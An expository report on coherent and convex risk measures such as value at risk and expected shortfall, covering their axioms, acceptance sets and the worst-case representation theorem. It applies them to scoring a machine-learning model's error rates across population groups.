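# Coherent and Convex Risk Measures, and Their Use to Aggregate Losses Across Groups

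## What is a risk measure, and how can it score a model across groups?

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number. Banks use these numbers to decide how much capital to hold, insurers to set reserves, and engineers to design structures that withstand storms of unknown strength. The modern theory dates from the late 1990s, when *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". Risk measures have since spread from financial engineering to nearly all of engineering and applied mathematics, as Royset recounts in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022).

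Machine learning adopted risk measures fairly late. There, the loss comes from a model's mistakes, for instance in predicting who will repay a loan. The model may make many more mistakes for some groups of people than for others, and an average over everybody can hide this. If we replace the bank's scenarios with groups, the theory of risk measures gives us a family of scores that range from the average loss to the loss of the worst-off group.

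### How much capital does a bank need?

Suppose a bank owns a portfolio whose value next month is uncertain. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) consider a set of possible scenarios, each of which gives the portfolio a profit or loss. A supervisor decides which portfolios are acceptable without added cash. The risk of a portfolio is the smallest amount of cash that would make it acceptable.

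Suppose a bank faces four equally likely scenarios, in which it loses 10, 10, 10 and 50 million euros. Its loss is a random variable, which is a function that assigns a number to every scenario, where each scenario has a probability. The expectation, or mean, is the sum of the values times their probabilities, here 20 million. If the bank holds 20 million, it can cover its losses in three of the scenarios but is 30 million short in the fourth. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls the mean "feeble" as a measure of risk. The mean is suitable when the same risk is taken so often that good and bad outcomes cancel out, but avoiding bankruptcy only on average is not enough.

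The supervisor could instead require the bank to cover its loss in every scenario, which takes 50 million. This is safe, but the requirement depends entirely on the worst scenario, however improbable. Adding a fifth scenario with a loss of 900 million and a probability of one in a million would raise the requirement to 900 million.

A quantile falls somewhere between these two. The 75% quantile of a loss is the smallest level that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least 75%. In the example, that level is 10 million. In finance, this number is called value at risk, and in 2015 Föllmer and Weber still described it as the industry standard. Under this measure, a portfolio is acceptable if the chance of a shortfall is no greater than some fixed level, in this case 25%. The problem is that value at risk ignores how large the losses above the quantile are. If the loss in the fourth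 scenario were 5 billion, 10 million would still be enough for the supervisor.

Another risk measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, averages over the worst part of the distribution. In the example, the worst half consists of losses of 50 and 10 million, so the requirement is their average, 30 million. The Bank for International Settlements' market-risk rules now require banks that use internal models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, which means averaging over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

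So the same four losses call for 10, 20, 30 or 50 million in capital, depending on what the supervisor finds acceptable.

Rockafellar observes that many people use "risk" to mean how much an outcome varies, while others use it to mean a stand-in for how bad the outcome is overall. A bank that is certain to lose 50 million faces no variation, but it still needs 50 million to cover the loss. The two meanings usually get separate names, and the distinction matters just as much for groups. A deviation measure, such as the standard deviation, is zero when the loss is the same in every scenario. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk measure as a "numerical surrogate for the overall hazard".

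### Losses or profits

Authors use different sign conventions. Artzner and colleagues, like Föllmer and Weber, describe a position by its profit, so large numbers are good. Rockafellar describes it by its cost, because people who work on optimisation are used to minimising. The cost need not be money; examples include pollution and underperformance. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, also work with losses, because they study misclassification, and note that a matching theory exists for gains.

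The convention from here on is losses: larger is always worse, and a gain is a negative loss. Let L be a loss and R a risk measure for losses. The corresponding profit is X = −L, and the same measure in profit form is ρ(X) = R(−X). The two conventions then differ in one line:

R(L + c) = R(L) + c, whereas ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

On the left, c is a sure extra loss, and on the right, m is sure extra cash. If the bank above needs 30 million, a sure extra loss of 5 million raises the requirement to 35 million, and 5 million in extra cash lowers it to 25 million. Both formulas describe the same bank, but their inequalities point in opposite directions, because more profit means less risk and more loss means more risk. A reader who applies a finance textbook's formula to error rates without changing the sign will therefore give better scores to models that make more errors.

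### How badly does a model do on each group?

Someone deciding whether to release a finished model has good reason to look beyond its average performance. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, collect cases in which models perform worse for particular groups, such as speech recognition that works poorly for Black speakers and people with minority accents. They attribute part of the problem to the data. They report that fewer than 5% of participants in cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white, and a model trained on such data learns from few examples of some of the people it will later serve.

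Scoring a model requires a loss function, which compares a prediction with the truth and returns a number. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities, squared error is common; Li and colleagues use it for a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The group loss is the average loss over the members of one group. With the 0-or-1 loss, if the model is wrong about 100 of a group's 1,000 members, the group loss is 0.10. The group share is the fraction of the population that belongs to the group.

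*Superquantiles at Work* (2022) assumes a population that splits unambiguously into subgroups and lists their losses in a loss vector, with one entry per subgroup. Real populations split less neatly. In the warfarin data, for example, the model's error looks quite different when Li and colleagues break it down by age and race together than when they take each attribute separately. For now, though, we assume that everyone belongs to exactly one group.

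A model's average loss over the whole population is the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by that group's share of the population. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, read this sum as an expectation. If we pick a person at random and record the average loss of that person's group, the result is a random variable whose possible values are the group losses and whose probabilities are the group shares. Ordinary training makes the mean of this variable small. The set-up doesn't require using the mean, and Williamson and Menon replace it with a more general "aggregator", a rule that turns the vector of group losses into one number.

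The number on the paper is the group's average loss, not the person's own. A group in which the model is wrong about a quarter of the members has the same group loss, 0.25, as a group in which every member has a loss of 0.25. However an aggregator treats differences between groups, it can't account for differences within a group, because averaging has already removed them.

Statisticians call any expected loss a "risk", so Williamson and Menon write "subgroup risk" for what this report calls a group loss. A risk measure in the finance sense is applied afterwards, to combine the group losses.

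### The dictionary

Each item on the bank's side now has a partner on the modeller's.

| The bank | The modeller |
|---|---|
| scenario | group |
| probability of a scenario | group share |
| loss in a scenario | group loss |
| uncertain loss (a random variable) | loss vector |
| risk measure | aggregator |
| required capital | aggregate score |

Dentcheva and Tian take the same approach more formally. They treat the components of a vector of errors as the points of a small probability space, give each point a weight, and apply a coherent risk measure to the resulting random variable. The weighted mean is the simplest case.

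The mathematics is the same in both columns, so a theorem about four numbers with four weights holds whether the numbers are millions of euros or error rates. But the reasons for wanting a particular property came from banking, and they don't automatically apply to groups. Only one of a bank's scenarios will happen, whereas all the groups bear their losses at the same time. A bank can use its cash reserve in whichever scenario occurs, but nobody can hold accuracy in reserve and give it to the group that turns out to need it. A scenario's probability is also usually a guess, whereas one can often count a group's share. The axioms may well suit groups too, but we would need to justify them separately, because a proof that holds in both columns doesn't show that a property is desirable in both.

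### Three models and four groups

A small example makes the choice concrete. Four groups each make up a quarter of the population, and three models have these error rates:

- Model A: 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.50
- Model B: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25
- Model C: 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.34

Model A's losses are those of the bank's portfolio with the decimal point moved. It does well for three groups and is wrong half the time for the fourth. Model B is mediocre for all four groups. Model C is excellent for one group and gets steadily worse across the others, but it does not do as badly for any group as A does for its fourth. The scores follow, and lower is better.

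| Aggregator | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | A, C, B |
| 75% quantile | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| Average of the worst two groups | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | B, A, C |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | B, C, A |

No two rows agree, and the choice between A and B shows this most clearly. If each group has 1,000 members, A makes 800 mistakes and B makes 1,000. Switching from A to B prevents 250 mistakes in the fourth group but adds 450 across the other three. A is better by the mean, but B is better by the maximum and by the average of the worst two groups, despite its 200 additional mistakes.

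Models A and C both have low mean losses, and both treat some groups much worse than others. Scores that emphasize the worst-served groups can rank the two models differently, depending on how strong the emphasis is. A's worst group has a loss of 0.50, but its second-worst has a loss of only 0.10. C's two worst groups have losses of 0.34 and 0.30. A therefore has a slightly lower average loss over its two worst groups, although its single worst loss is much higher than C's. Someone who cares about the worst-off groups must still decide how much weight to give the very worst one before choosing between the models.

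The quantile row shows the same problem the bank had with value at risk. Model A has the best score of the three, 0.10, and would keep that score even if it were wrong about every member of the fourth group.

The standard deviation of the group losses measures inequality directly. It is 0 for B, about 0.12 for C and about 0.17 for A, which is the same order that the maximum gives here. But a model that is wrong half the time for all four groups also has a standard deviation of 0, so it would tie with B for first place even though nobody would want it. A deviation measure depends on how much the losses differ between groups, not on how large they are, which is why Williamson and Menon add the deviation to the mean instead of using it alone.

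Equal group shares keep the arithmetic simple, but they make the mean look more sensitive to a high error rate in one group than it is when that group is small. Suppose that the fourth group is only 4% of the population and the other three are 32% each. Model A's mean falls from 0.20 to 0.116, although no group's error rate has changed. Its maximum is still 0.50, and model B's mean and maximum are both still 0.25. If model A were wrong about every member of the small group, its mean would rise only to 0.136, a little over half of B's.

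## What do the axioms demand?

The mean, a quantile, the average of the worst half and the maximum can each rank the same losses differently. One way to choose among such scores is to decide what any sensible score must do, then check which ones qualify. Artzner and colleagues did this for banks and exchanges with four requirements, which they called axioms.

From here on, L and M are two uncertain losses over the same scenarios, and R(L) is the score of L.

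### Monotonicity and translation invariance

Monotonicity is the most basic axiom:

if L ≤ M in every scenario, then R(L) ≤ R(M).

Under the monotonicity axiom, a bank that never loses more than its rival, whatever happens, should not have to hold more capital. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, call this "a minimum requirement for a reasonable risk measure". Rockafellar points out that a popular traditional measure, which adds some multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss as a safety margin, does not meet it.

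Suppose a portfolio's score is its mean loss plus two standard deviations, and there are two equally likely scenarios. Portfolio M loses 10 million in both. Portfolio L loses 10 million in one and nothing in the other, so it is never worse than M and sometimes better. M has a mean loss of 10 million and a standard deviation of 0, so it scores 10 million. L has a mean loss of 5 million and a standard deviation of 5 million, so it scores 15 million. The owner of L would have to hold 5 million more than the owner of M because L might lose less.

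Translation invariance fixes the effect of a certain loss:

R(L + c) = R(L) + c for every constant c.

Setting c = −R(L) in this rule gives R(L − R(L)) = 0. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) reads this to mean that a bank that sets aside capital equal to its score is left with a loss whose score is zero. This lets us treat the score as an amount of money. The variance, for example, fails the axiom because adding a fixed amount to the loss does not change it.

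The axiom assumes that capital and losses are measured in money of the same date. At 5% interest, 100 euros set aside today cover a loss of 105 euros in a year, so Föllmer and Weber convert every future amount into today's money. If the interest rate is uncertain, no fixed conversion exists. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) describes a weaker axiom for such cases, cash subadditivity, under which a guaranteed extra loss of c raises the score by at most c.

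Together, the two axioms limit how much an error in estimating losses can change the risk score. Suppose a bank's estimate M differs from its true loss L by at most 2 million in any scenario. Then L ≤ M + 2, so R(L) ≤ R(M + 2) = R(M) + 2. Swapping L and M gives R(M) ≤ R(L) + 2, so the score is also off by at most 2 million. Wang (2016), in *Axiomatic Theory of Monetary Risk Measures*, states this for every measure that satisfies both axioms. Such measures are called "monetary".

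### Mergers, copies and mixtures

Subadditivity compares the score of a combined loss with the scores of its parts:

R(L + M) ≤ R(L) + R(M).

Artzner and colleagues justified subadditivity with the phrase "a merger does not create extra risk". If two banks pool their balance sheets, a gain on one side can offset a loss on the other. Without the axiom, the capital requirement for a whole firm could be larger than the total for its parts, and the firm could reduce it by splitting into two companies that together held the same loans. *Expected Shortfall*, which argues for replacing value at risk with CVaR, adds that a supervisor who has set the capital of each branch of a bank by that branch's own risk should be able to trust that the total is enough for the whole bank.

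Positive homogeneity ties the score to the size of the loss:

R(tL) = tR(L) for every t > 0.

Wang gives two reasons for positive homogeneity. First, switching from euros to cents multiplies every loss by 100, and this should change only the number that expresses the requirement, not the requirement itself. Second, if a bank holds n copies of a position with loss L, subadditivity gives R(nL) ≤ nR(L). But the copies gain and lose together, so holding more of them brings no diversification, and the requirement should not be less than nR(L).

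A measure with these four properties is coherent. Convexity is a fifth property, and it concerns a bank that divides its money between two positions instead of holding both in full:

R(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λR(L) + (1 − λ)R(M) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Convexity means that a bank with half its money in each of two positions needs at most the average of their capital requirements. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) extended the theory from coherent measures to convex ones, which satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity but need not grow in proportion to the size of the position.

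### Two loans and value at risk

Value at risk at a confidence level p, such as 95%, is the p-quantile of the loss L, which is the smallest x for which the probability of L ≤ x is at least p. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but it is not subadditive, as a small example shows. A bank makes two loans of 100 each. Each borrower defaults with a probability of 4%, independently of the other, and the bank loses the full 100 on a loan that defaults.

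A single loan has a 96% probability of losing nothing. This is more than 95%, so its VaR is 0. The probability that neither loan in the pair defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is less than 95%, so the pair's VaR must be above 0. The pair's loss is at most 100 with a probability of 99.84%, so its VaR is 100, although the VaRs of the two separate loans add up to 0.

By contrast, CVaR over the worst 5% is lower for the pair than the sum of the two loans' separate CVaRs. For a single loan, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and 1% with no loss, so the average is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80. Kou and Peng use a definition that allows this split by counting only the part of an outcome's probability that falls within the tail. For the pair, both borrowers default with a probability of 0.16%, and the remaining 4.84% of the tail consists of single defaults. The average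 is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2, well below 2 × 80 = 160.

| | One loan | Two loans in two firms, total | Two loans in one firm | Half of each loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 51.6 |

The first and last columns are directly comparable because the bank lends 100 in both cases. Spreading the money over two borrowers raises the VaR from 0 to 50 but lowers the CVaR from 80 to 51.6. Under the VaR rule, a bank could also put each of 25 such loans into a separate company. The total requirement would be zero, although on average one of the 25 borrowers would default.

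*Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (2017) describes how an insurance group under a VaR-type rule could hide its downside risk by moving money between its subsidiaries. The paper also warns that, even when the regulator looks at a consolidated balance sheet, the group can exploit its subsidiaries' limited liability by letting one subsidiary fail at its creditors' expense. A subadditive measure removes the incentive to split that the capital rule itself creates, but the incentive created by limited liability remains.

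VaR correctly measures how much capital a single firm needs to keep its probability of failure below 5%. A firm that holds both loans and no capital fails with a probability of 7.84%, and it needs 100 to bring that below 5%. But if two firms hold one loan each, the probability that at least one of them fails is also 7.84%. Splitting the bank brings each firm's probability of failure below 5%, so VaR requires no capital from either, even though defaults are as likely as before.

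VaR is subadditive for some losses. If the losses are jointly normal, VaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Wang extends the result to the wider family of elliptical distributions, for levels of at least 50%. Föllmer and Weber give a general way to construct cases where subadditivity fails. They use two events that each have a probability below the threshold, but the probability that at least one happens is above it. Loans fit this pattern well because they usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a lot. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives another counterexample, with independent losses that follow a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal one.

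Kou and Peng would keep a quantile anyway. One reason is that a supervisor can compare competing quantile forecasts by their average penalty against actual outcomes, whereas no such penalty exists for CVaR on its own. They propose using the median of the worst part of the distribution instead of its mean. For the worst 5%, this is VaR at 97.5%. In the loan example it gives 100 for each loan and 100 for the pair, so the violation disappears. However, a higher confidence level only moves the problem to rarer defaults. If the default probability is 2% instead of 4%, each loan scores 0 again and the pair scores 100.

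### Which positions need no extra capital?

Translation invariance gives an exact form to the idea of risk as the least capital that makes a position acceptable. The acceptance set of a risk measure contains every loss with R(L) ≤ 0. If m is an amount of capital, then L − m is acceptable exactly when R(L − m) ≤ 0, which by translation invariance means R(L) ≤ m. So

R(L) = the least m for which L − m is acceptable.

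We can also start from a set of acceptable losses, as Wang does. The set must contain every loss that is no larger than one already in it, and a guaranteed loss must become unacceptable once it is large enough. The same formula then produces a monetary risk measure. Accepting positions whose probability of a loss is at most 5% produces VaR at 95%. Accepting only positions that can never lose produces the maximum loss, and accepting those that at least break even on average produces the mean loss.

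We can draw these sets for two equally likely scenarios. The horizontal axis shows the loss in the first scenario, and the vertical axis shows the loss in the second. A position that loses 40 in the first scenario and gains 20 in the second is the point (40, −20). Each unit of capital moves the point one unit left and one unit down, and the score is the amount of capital needed to reach the acceptance set.

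- For the maximum, the set is the lower-left quarter of the plane, and the position needs 40.
- For the mean, it is everything on or below the diagonal line x + y = 0, and the position needs 10.
- For CVaR over the worst three quarters, the worse scenario has a weight of 2/3 and the better one 1/3. The set is a wedge that is larger than the quarter but smaller than the half-plane, and the position needs 20.

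All three sets are convex, so the line segment between any two acceptable points stays inside the set. They are also cones, so every positive multiple of an acceptable point is acceptable. A monetary risk measure is convex exactly when its acceptance set is convex, and coherent exactly when that set is a convex cone. Wang credits the first result to Föllmer and Schied and the second to Artzner and colleagues.

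The proof is short. If R is convex and two losses have scores of zero or less, any mixture of them also has a score of zero or less, so the set is convex. Now suppose instead that the set is convex. The losses L − R(L) and M − R(M) both have a score of exactly zero, so they are acceptable, and so is their mixture

λL + (1 − λ)M − [λR(L) + (1 − λ)R(M)].

Its score is therefore at most zero. The bracket is a constant, so by translation invariance we can move it to the other side, which gives the convexity inequality. Now suppose the acceptable losses form a cone. Since L − R(L) is acceptable, so is t(L − R(L)) for any t > 0, which gives R(tL) ≤ tR(L). Applying the same step to tL with the factor 1/t gives the reverse inequality, so R is positively homogeneous. Conversely, if R is positively homogeneous, then R(tL) = tR(L), which is at most zero whenever R(L) is, so the acceptable losses form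 a cone.

The acceptance set for VaR is not convex. In the loan example, each loan on its own is acceptable without capital, but a portfolio holding half of each is not.

Föllmer and Weber use acceptance sets to show that quasi-convexity, a seemingly weaker diversification requirement, implies convexity. Quasi-convexity requires only that a mixture never score worse than the worse of its two components. This makes the acceptance set convex, so by the argument above the measure must satisfy the full convexity inequality. The argument relies on translation invariance, and under cash subadditivity a quasi-convex measure need not be convex.

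### How the axioms depend on one another

Authors list different axioms for the same class of measures because some axioms follow from others. Positive homogeneity, for instance, implies that a zero loss has a score of zero, since R(0) = R(2 × 0) = 2R(0).

It also makes convexity and subadditivity equivalent. Assume that R is positively homogeneous and convex. Then

R(L + M) = 2R(½L + ½M) ≤ 2[½R(L) + ½R(M)] = R(L) + R(M).

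The first step uses homogeneity and the second convexity. Conversely, if R is positively homogeneous and subadditive, then

R(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ R(λL) + R((1 − λ)M) = λR(L) + (1 − λ)R(M).

This is why *Submodular risk measures* (2026) can define a coherent measure as a convex one that is also positively homogeneous, without mentioning subadditivity.

Any two of the three properties imply the third, a result that Wang traces to work by Deprez and Gerber in 1985. The remaining case, from convexity and subadditivity to homogeneity, needs the extra assumption that R(0) = 0, since otherwise the mean plus one million would be a counterexample. Under this assumption, convexity gives R(nL) ≥ nR(L) for every positive whole number n, because L is a mixture of nL and 0. Subadditivity gives R(nL) ≤ nR(L), so the two are equal. As a function of t, R(tL) is therefore a convex curve that meets the straight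 line tR(L) at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A convex curve that meets a line at three points must coincide with it between them, so R(tL) = tR(L) for every t ≥ 0.

When R is subadditive, two simpler conditions can also replace the two monetary axioms. The first is that R gives every certain loss c the score c. Then R(L + c) ≤ R(L) + c and R(L) = R(L + c − c) ≤ R(L + c) − c, so R is translation invariant. The second is that R never gives a positive score to a position that can't lose money. This makes R monotone, because if L ≤ M, then L − M is never positive, so R(L) ≤ R(M) + R(L − M) ≤ R(M).

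### Is a position ten times larger ten times as risky?

In the two-scenario wedge, a position that either loses 10 euros or gains 20 is barely acceptable. By the cone property, a position that either loses 10 billion euros or gains 20 billion is then acceptable too. Föllmer and Weber call this feature of coherent measures questionable from a financial point of view.

One reason is that large positions are hard to sell. Scandolo and Acerbi (2011), in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, take an example from the order book of the Italian company Poltrone Frau. Buyers offered 0.925 euros a share for the first 3,300 shares, 0.92 for the next 1,000 and 0.90 after that. Somebody selling 3,300 shares got the best price for all of them. Somebody selling 5,000 received 4,602.50 euros, which is 22.50 less than the best price would suggest. They also priced the sale of a portfolio of 36 US stocks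 at four sizes, keeping the proportions fixed:

| Portfolio | Cost of selling it all | As a share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | about $2,000 | 0.20% |
| $10 million | $175,000 | 1.74% |
| $100 million | $11.2 million | 11.23% |
| $1 billion | $147.8 million | 14.78% |

Increasing the amount from 1 million to 10 million dollars multiplies the cost by almost 90, so a rule that multiplies the requirement by only 10 seems to leave out most of that increase.

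Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, reply that the objection rests on confusing a portfolio with its loss. Positive homogeneity applies when the loss in every scenario is ten times larger. An investor who buys ten times as many shares may face a loss that is 15 times larger, and a coherent measure then gives a score that is 15 times larger. Their framework values a portfolio by what it would fetch if the owner had to raise a given amount of cash, and the value of a blend of two portfolios is then at least the same blend of their values. Because R is monotone and convex, the score is a convex function of the portfolio, but it need not grow in proportion to the portfolio's size, even though R itself is coherent.

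This deals well with the cost of selling, but it is less convincing for a related objection that Wang lists, that a very large loss can make it hard for the owner to raise cash for other obligations. In that case, the size of the loss itself causes the problem. We could add the cost of emergency borrowing to L, but that cost depends on how much capital the bank already holds, which is what R(L) is supposed to determine.

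### When a merged firm fails

Subadditivity has critics too. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, look at the uncovered loss, the part of a loss that exceeds the firm's capital and falls on its customers. If two firms merge and keep all their capital, the uncovered loss cannot grow, because one firm's surplus can cover the other's shortfall. But a subadditive measure allows the merged firm to hold less capital than the two firms held separately.

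For the two loans, the merger is still an improvement. Under CVaR, each separate firm holds 80 and has a 4% chance of leaving 20 uncovered, so the two firms together leave an average of 1.6 uncovered. The merged firm holds 103.2 and has a 0.16% chance of leaving 96.8 uncovered, an average of about 0.15.

Dhaene and colleagues construct a case in which a merger instead raises the average uncovered loss. Two insurers each have a loss uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The losses are independent when they are below 0.9, but whenever one exceeds 0.9, the two are equal. CVaR over the worst 15% requires capital of 0.925 from each insurer, or 1.85 in total, but only 1.8 from the merged firm. The average uncovered loss rises from about 0.0056 to 0.01. Merging gives no protection in the scenarios where capital runs out, because both insurers have equally large losses, and the merged firm has less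 capital to cover them.

They prove that this conflict is hard to avoid, because a subadditive measure can guarantee that no merger increases the uncovered loss in any scenario only if merging barely reduces the required capital. They therefore also count the cost of capital. Under their "regulator's condition", a merger must not increase the average uncovered loss plus ε times the capital, where ε is the yearly cost of holding one unit. Every subadditive measure that requires at least as much capital as VaR at level 1 − ε meets this condition. In the insurers' case, with ε at 0.15, the uncovered loss rises by 0.0044, but the cost of capital falls by 0.0075. The condition suits a regulator who thinks idle capital has a real cost, but not one who only wants claims paid.

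A merger can also spread one bank's losses to the other bank's creditors. Suppose banks A and B each have 100 in capital, and A loses 220 while B loses nothing. If they are separate, A fails with 120 unpaid and B survives. If they have merged, only 20 goes unpaid, but B's depositors and lenders are now creditors of a failed bank, and some of those lenders may be banks that fail in turn. *Bigger is not Always Safer* uses cases like this, and mergers that increase deposit insurance payouts, to argue that we should reject subadditivity altogether.

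One reply is similar to the reply about illiquid shares. The axiom compares R(L + M) with R(L) + R(M), where L and M are the same losses in both expressions. Dhaene and colleagues explicitly assume that a merger leaves the two losses unchanged, and they add that a real merger may change a firm's management, strategy and costs, and therefore its losses. If the harm to other banks counts as part of the loss, the merged firm's loss can exceed L + M in some scenarios, and a subadditive measure can then give it a higher score than the two separate firms' scores combined. The axiom still holds, but the claim that a merger creates no extra risk applies only to mergers that leave those losses unchanged.

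## Why is a coherent risk measure a worst case over weightings?

In the two-scenario picture, the acceptance set for CVaR over the worst three quarters was a wedge. Two straight lines bound the wedge, and each line corresponds to a weighted average. A position that loses x in the first scenario and y in the second lies inside the wedge when

⅔x + ⅓y ≤ 0 and ⅓x + ⅔y ≤ 0.

For the position (40, −20), the two weighted averages are 20 and 0, and the score is the larger one, 20. Two pairs of weights also define the quarter-plane for the maximum, each putting all the weight on one scenario. A single pair, ½ and ½, defines the half-plane for the mean.

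Every coherent risk measure has this form, as Artzner and colleagues proved for finitely many scenarios. Suppose that there are n scenarios and that L₁, …, Lₙ are the losses in them. A weighting q is a list of n non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It is a probability distribution over the scenarios, but it may differ from the actual probabilities p. The expected loss under q is

q·L = q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ.

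The representation theorem states that R is coherent exactly when there is a set Q of weightings such that, for every loss L,

R(L) = the largest value of q·L over all q in Q.

A supervisor who accepts the four axioms has, in effect, picked a set of probability distributions and decided to prepare for the one that gives the highest expected loss.

### From weightings to axioms

One direction is easy. Take any set Q and define R by the formula. If L ≤ M in every scenario, then q·L ≤ q·M for every q, because no weight is negative, so R is monotone. Adding c to every loss adds c to q·L, because the weights sum to 1, so R is translation invariant. Multiplying every loss by a positive t multiplies every q·L by t, which gives positive homogeneity. For subadditivity, let q be the worst weighting for the combined loss L + M. Then

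R(L + M) = q·L + q·M ≤ R(L) + R(M),

because q is also one of the candidates for L and for M separately, and the worst candidate for each may be a different one. In the wedge example, (40, −20) is worst under the weights ⅔ and ⅓, and (−20, 40) is worst under ⅓ and ⅔. Each position scores 20. Their sum is a certain loss of 20, which scores 20 and not 40.

### From axioms to weightings

To prove the other direction, we start from a coherent R and find the weightings. The proof below is a finite version of Delbaen's (2000) proof in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, which covers a much larger class of losses.

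Let A be the acceptance set, the set of losses L with R(L) ≤ 0. We know that A is a convex cone. It also contains its boundary. Changing every loss by at most ε changes the score of a monetary measure by at most ε, so a limit of acceptable losses is acceptable.

Take any loss L and any number s below R(L). By translation invariance, L − s has the score R(L) − s. This is positive, so L − s lies outside A. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with A on one side and L − s on the other. Because A is a cone, the surface can pass through the origin. In symbols, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ such that

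w·M ≤ 0 for every acceptable M, but w·(L − s) > 0.

These numbers are not yet a weighting, and the two monetary axioms make them one.

*Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative.* Consider a position that gains 1 in scenario i and breaks even in all the others. Its loss never exceeds zero, so by monotonicity its score is at most R(0) = 0, and it is acceptable. Acceptable positions satisfy w·M ≤ 0, and for this one w·M = −wᵢ, so wᵢ ≥ 0.

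*Translation invariance fixes their sum.* The w's can't all be zero, since w·(L − s) is positive, so we can divide them by their sum and call the result q. Now take any loss M. By translation invariance, M − R(M) has a score of zero, so it is acceptable and q·(M − R(M)) ≤ 0. Since q sums to 1, this means

q·M ≤ R(M) for every loss M.

Let Q be the set of all weightings with this last property. No weighting in Q gives L an expected loss above R(L), and the separation produced a weighting in Q that gives L an expected loss above s. We can choose s as close to R(L) as we like, so the worst-case expected loss of L over Q is R(L). Q is closed and bounded, so some weighting in Q gives L this expected loss.

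Dividing by the sum is the only scaling that works, because the weights w must sum to 1. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) shows this using guaranteed outcomes. Suppose w·M ≤ R(M) for every M. A guaranteed loss of 1 has a score of 1, so the weights sum to at most 1. A guaranteed gain of 1 has a score of −1, so minus their sum is at most −1, which means they sum to at least 1.

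Dropping an axiom shows what it contributes. The mean plus two standard deviations, which failed monotonicity, is still a worst case of a kind. With two equally likely scenarios, it equals the larger of

1.5x − 0.5y and 1.5y − 0.5x.

The weights sum to 1, but one is negative, so a larger loss in the better scenario lowers the score. Twice the mean is monotone, but its weights sum to 2, so a certain loss of 10 million would require 20 million in capital. Value at risk is not the worst case over any set Q of weightings. If it were, each of the two loans would have an expected loss of at most 0 under every q in Q, and so would a portfolio holding half of each. But that portfolio's value at risk is 50.

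If R is convex but not positively homogeneous, A need not be a cone, and the separating surface may not pass through the origin. The formula then subtracts an amount for each weighting, given by a penalty function.

### Sets for the mean, the maximum and CVaR

| Score | Weightings in Q |
|---|---|
| Mean | only the actual probabilities p |
| Maximum | every weighting |
| CVaR with tail fraction β | every weighting with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/β for all i |

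The rule for CVaR follows from maximizing q·L with a cap on each weight. We give the worst scenario its full cap, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. A scenario with probability pᵢ that lies wholly in the worst β of outcomes receives pᵢ/β, which is its share of that tail. The last scenario to receive weight may get less than its cap, and this smaller weight is the fractional weight in the formula that Aichele and colleagues give for estimating CVaR from a sample.

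For the single loan with a 4% chance of default, setting β = 5% caps the reweighted probability of default at 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, which again gives a score of 80.

When β = 1, every cap equals the actual probability. Since the weights must sum to 1, p is the only allowed weighting, and CVaR is the mean. When β is no larger than the smallest probability, every cap is at least 1, so all the weight can go on the largest loss, and CVaR is the maximum.

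For models A, B and C, each group has a share of ¼, so at β = ½ no group can have a weight above ½.

| Model | Group losses | Worst weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 | ½ on the fourth group, ½ spread over the others in any way | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | any allowed weighting | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.34 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 0.32 |

The weights 0, 0, ½, ½ are worst for all three models, but only because none of the models does worse on an earlier group than on a later one. If we swap A's losses on the first and fourth groups, its losses become 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10. Its CVaR is still 0.30, but the fixed weights 0, 0, ½, ½ would give it 0.10. We need a set of weightings because different models can have their highest losses on different groups.

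Other sets give other scores. Robust statisticians, who study methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong, often use the set that Martin (2022), in *Details from the Week 03a example*, defines. It contains every mixture of 1 − ε parts of a fixed distribution and ε parts of any distribution whatever. With p as the fixed distribution, the worst case puts the free part on the largest loss, which gives

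(1 − ε) × mean + ε × maximum.

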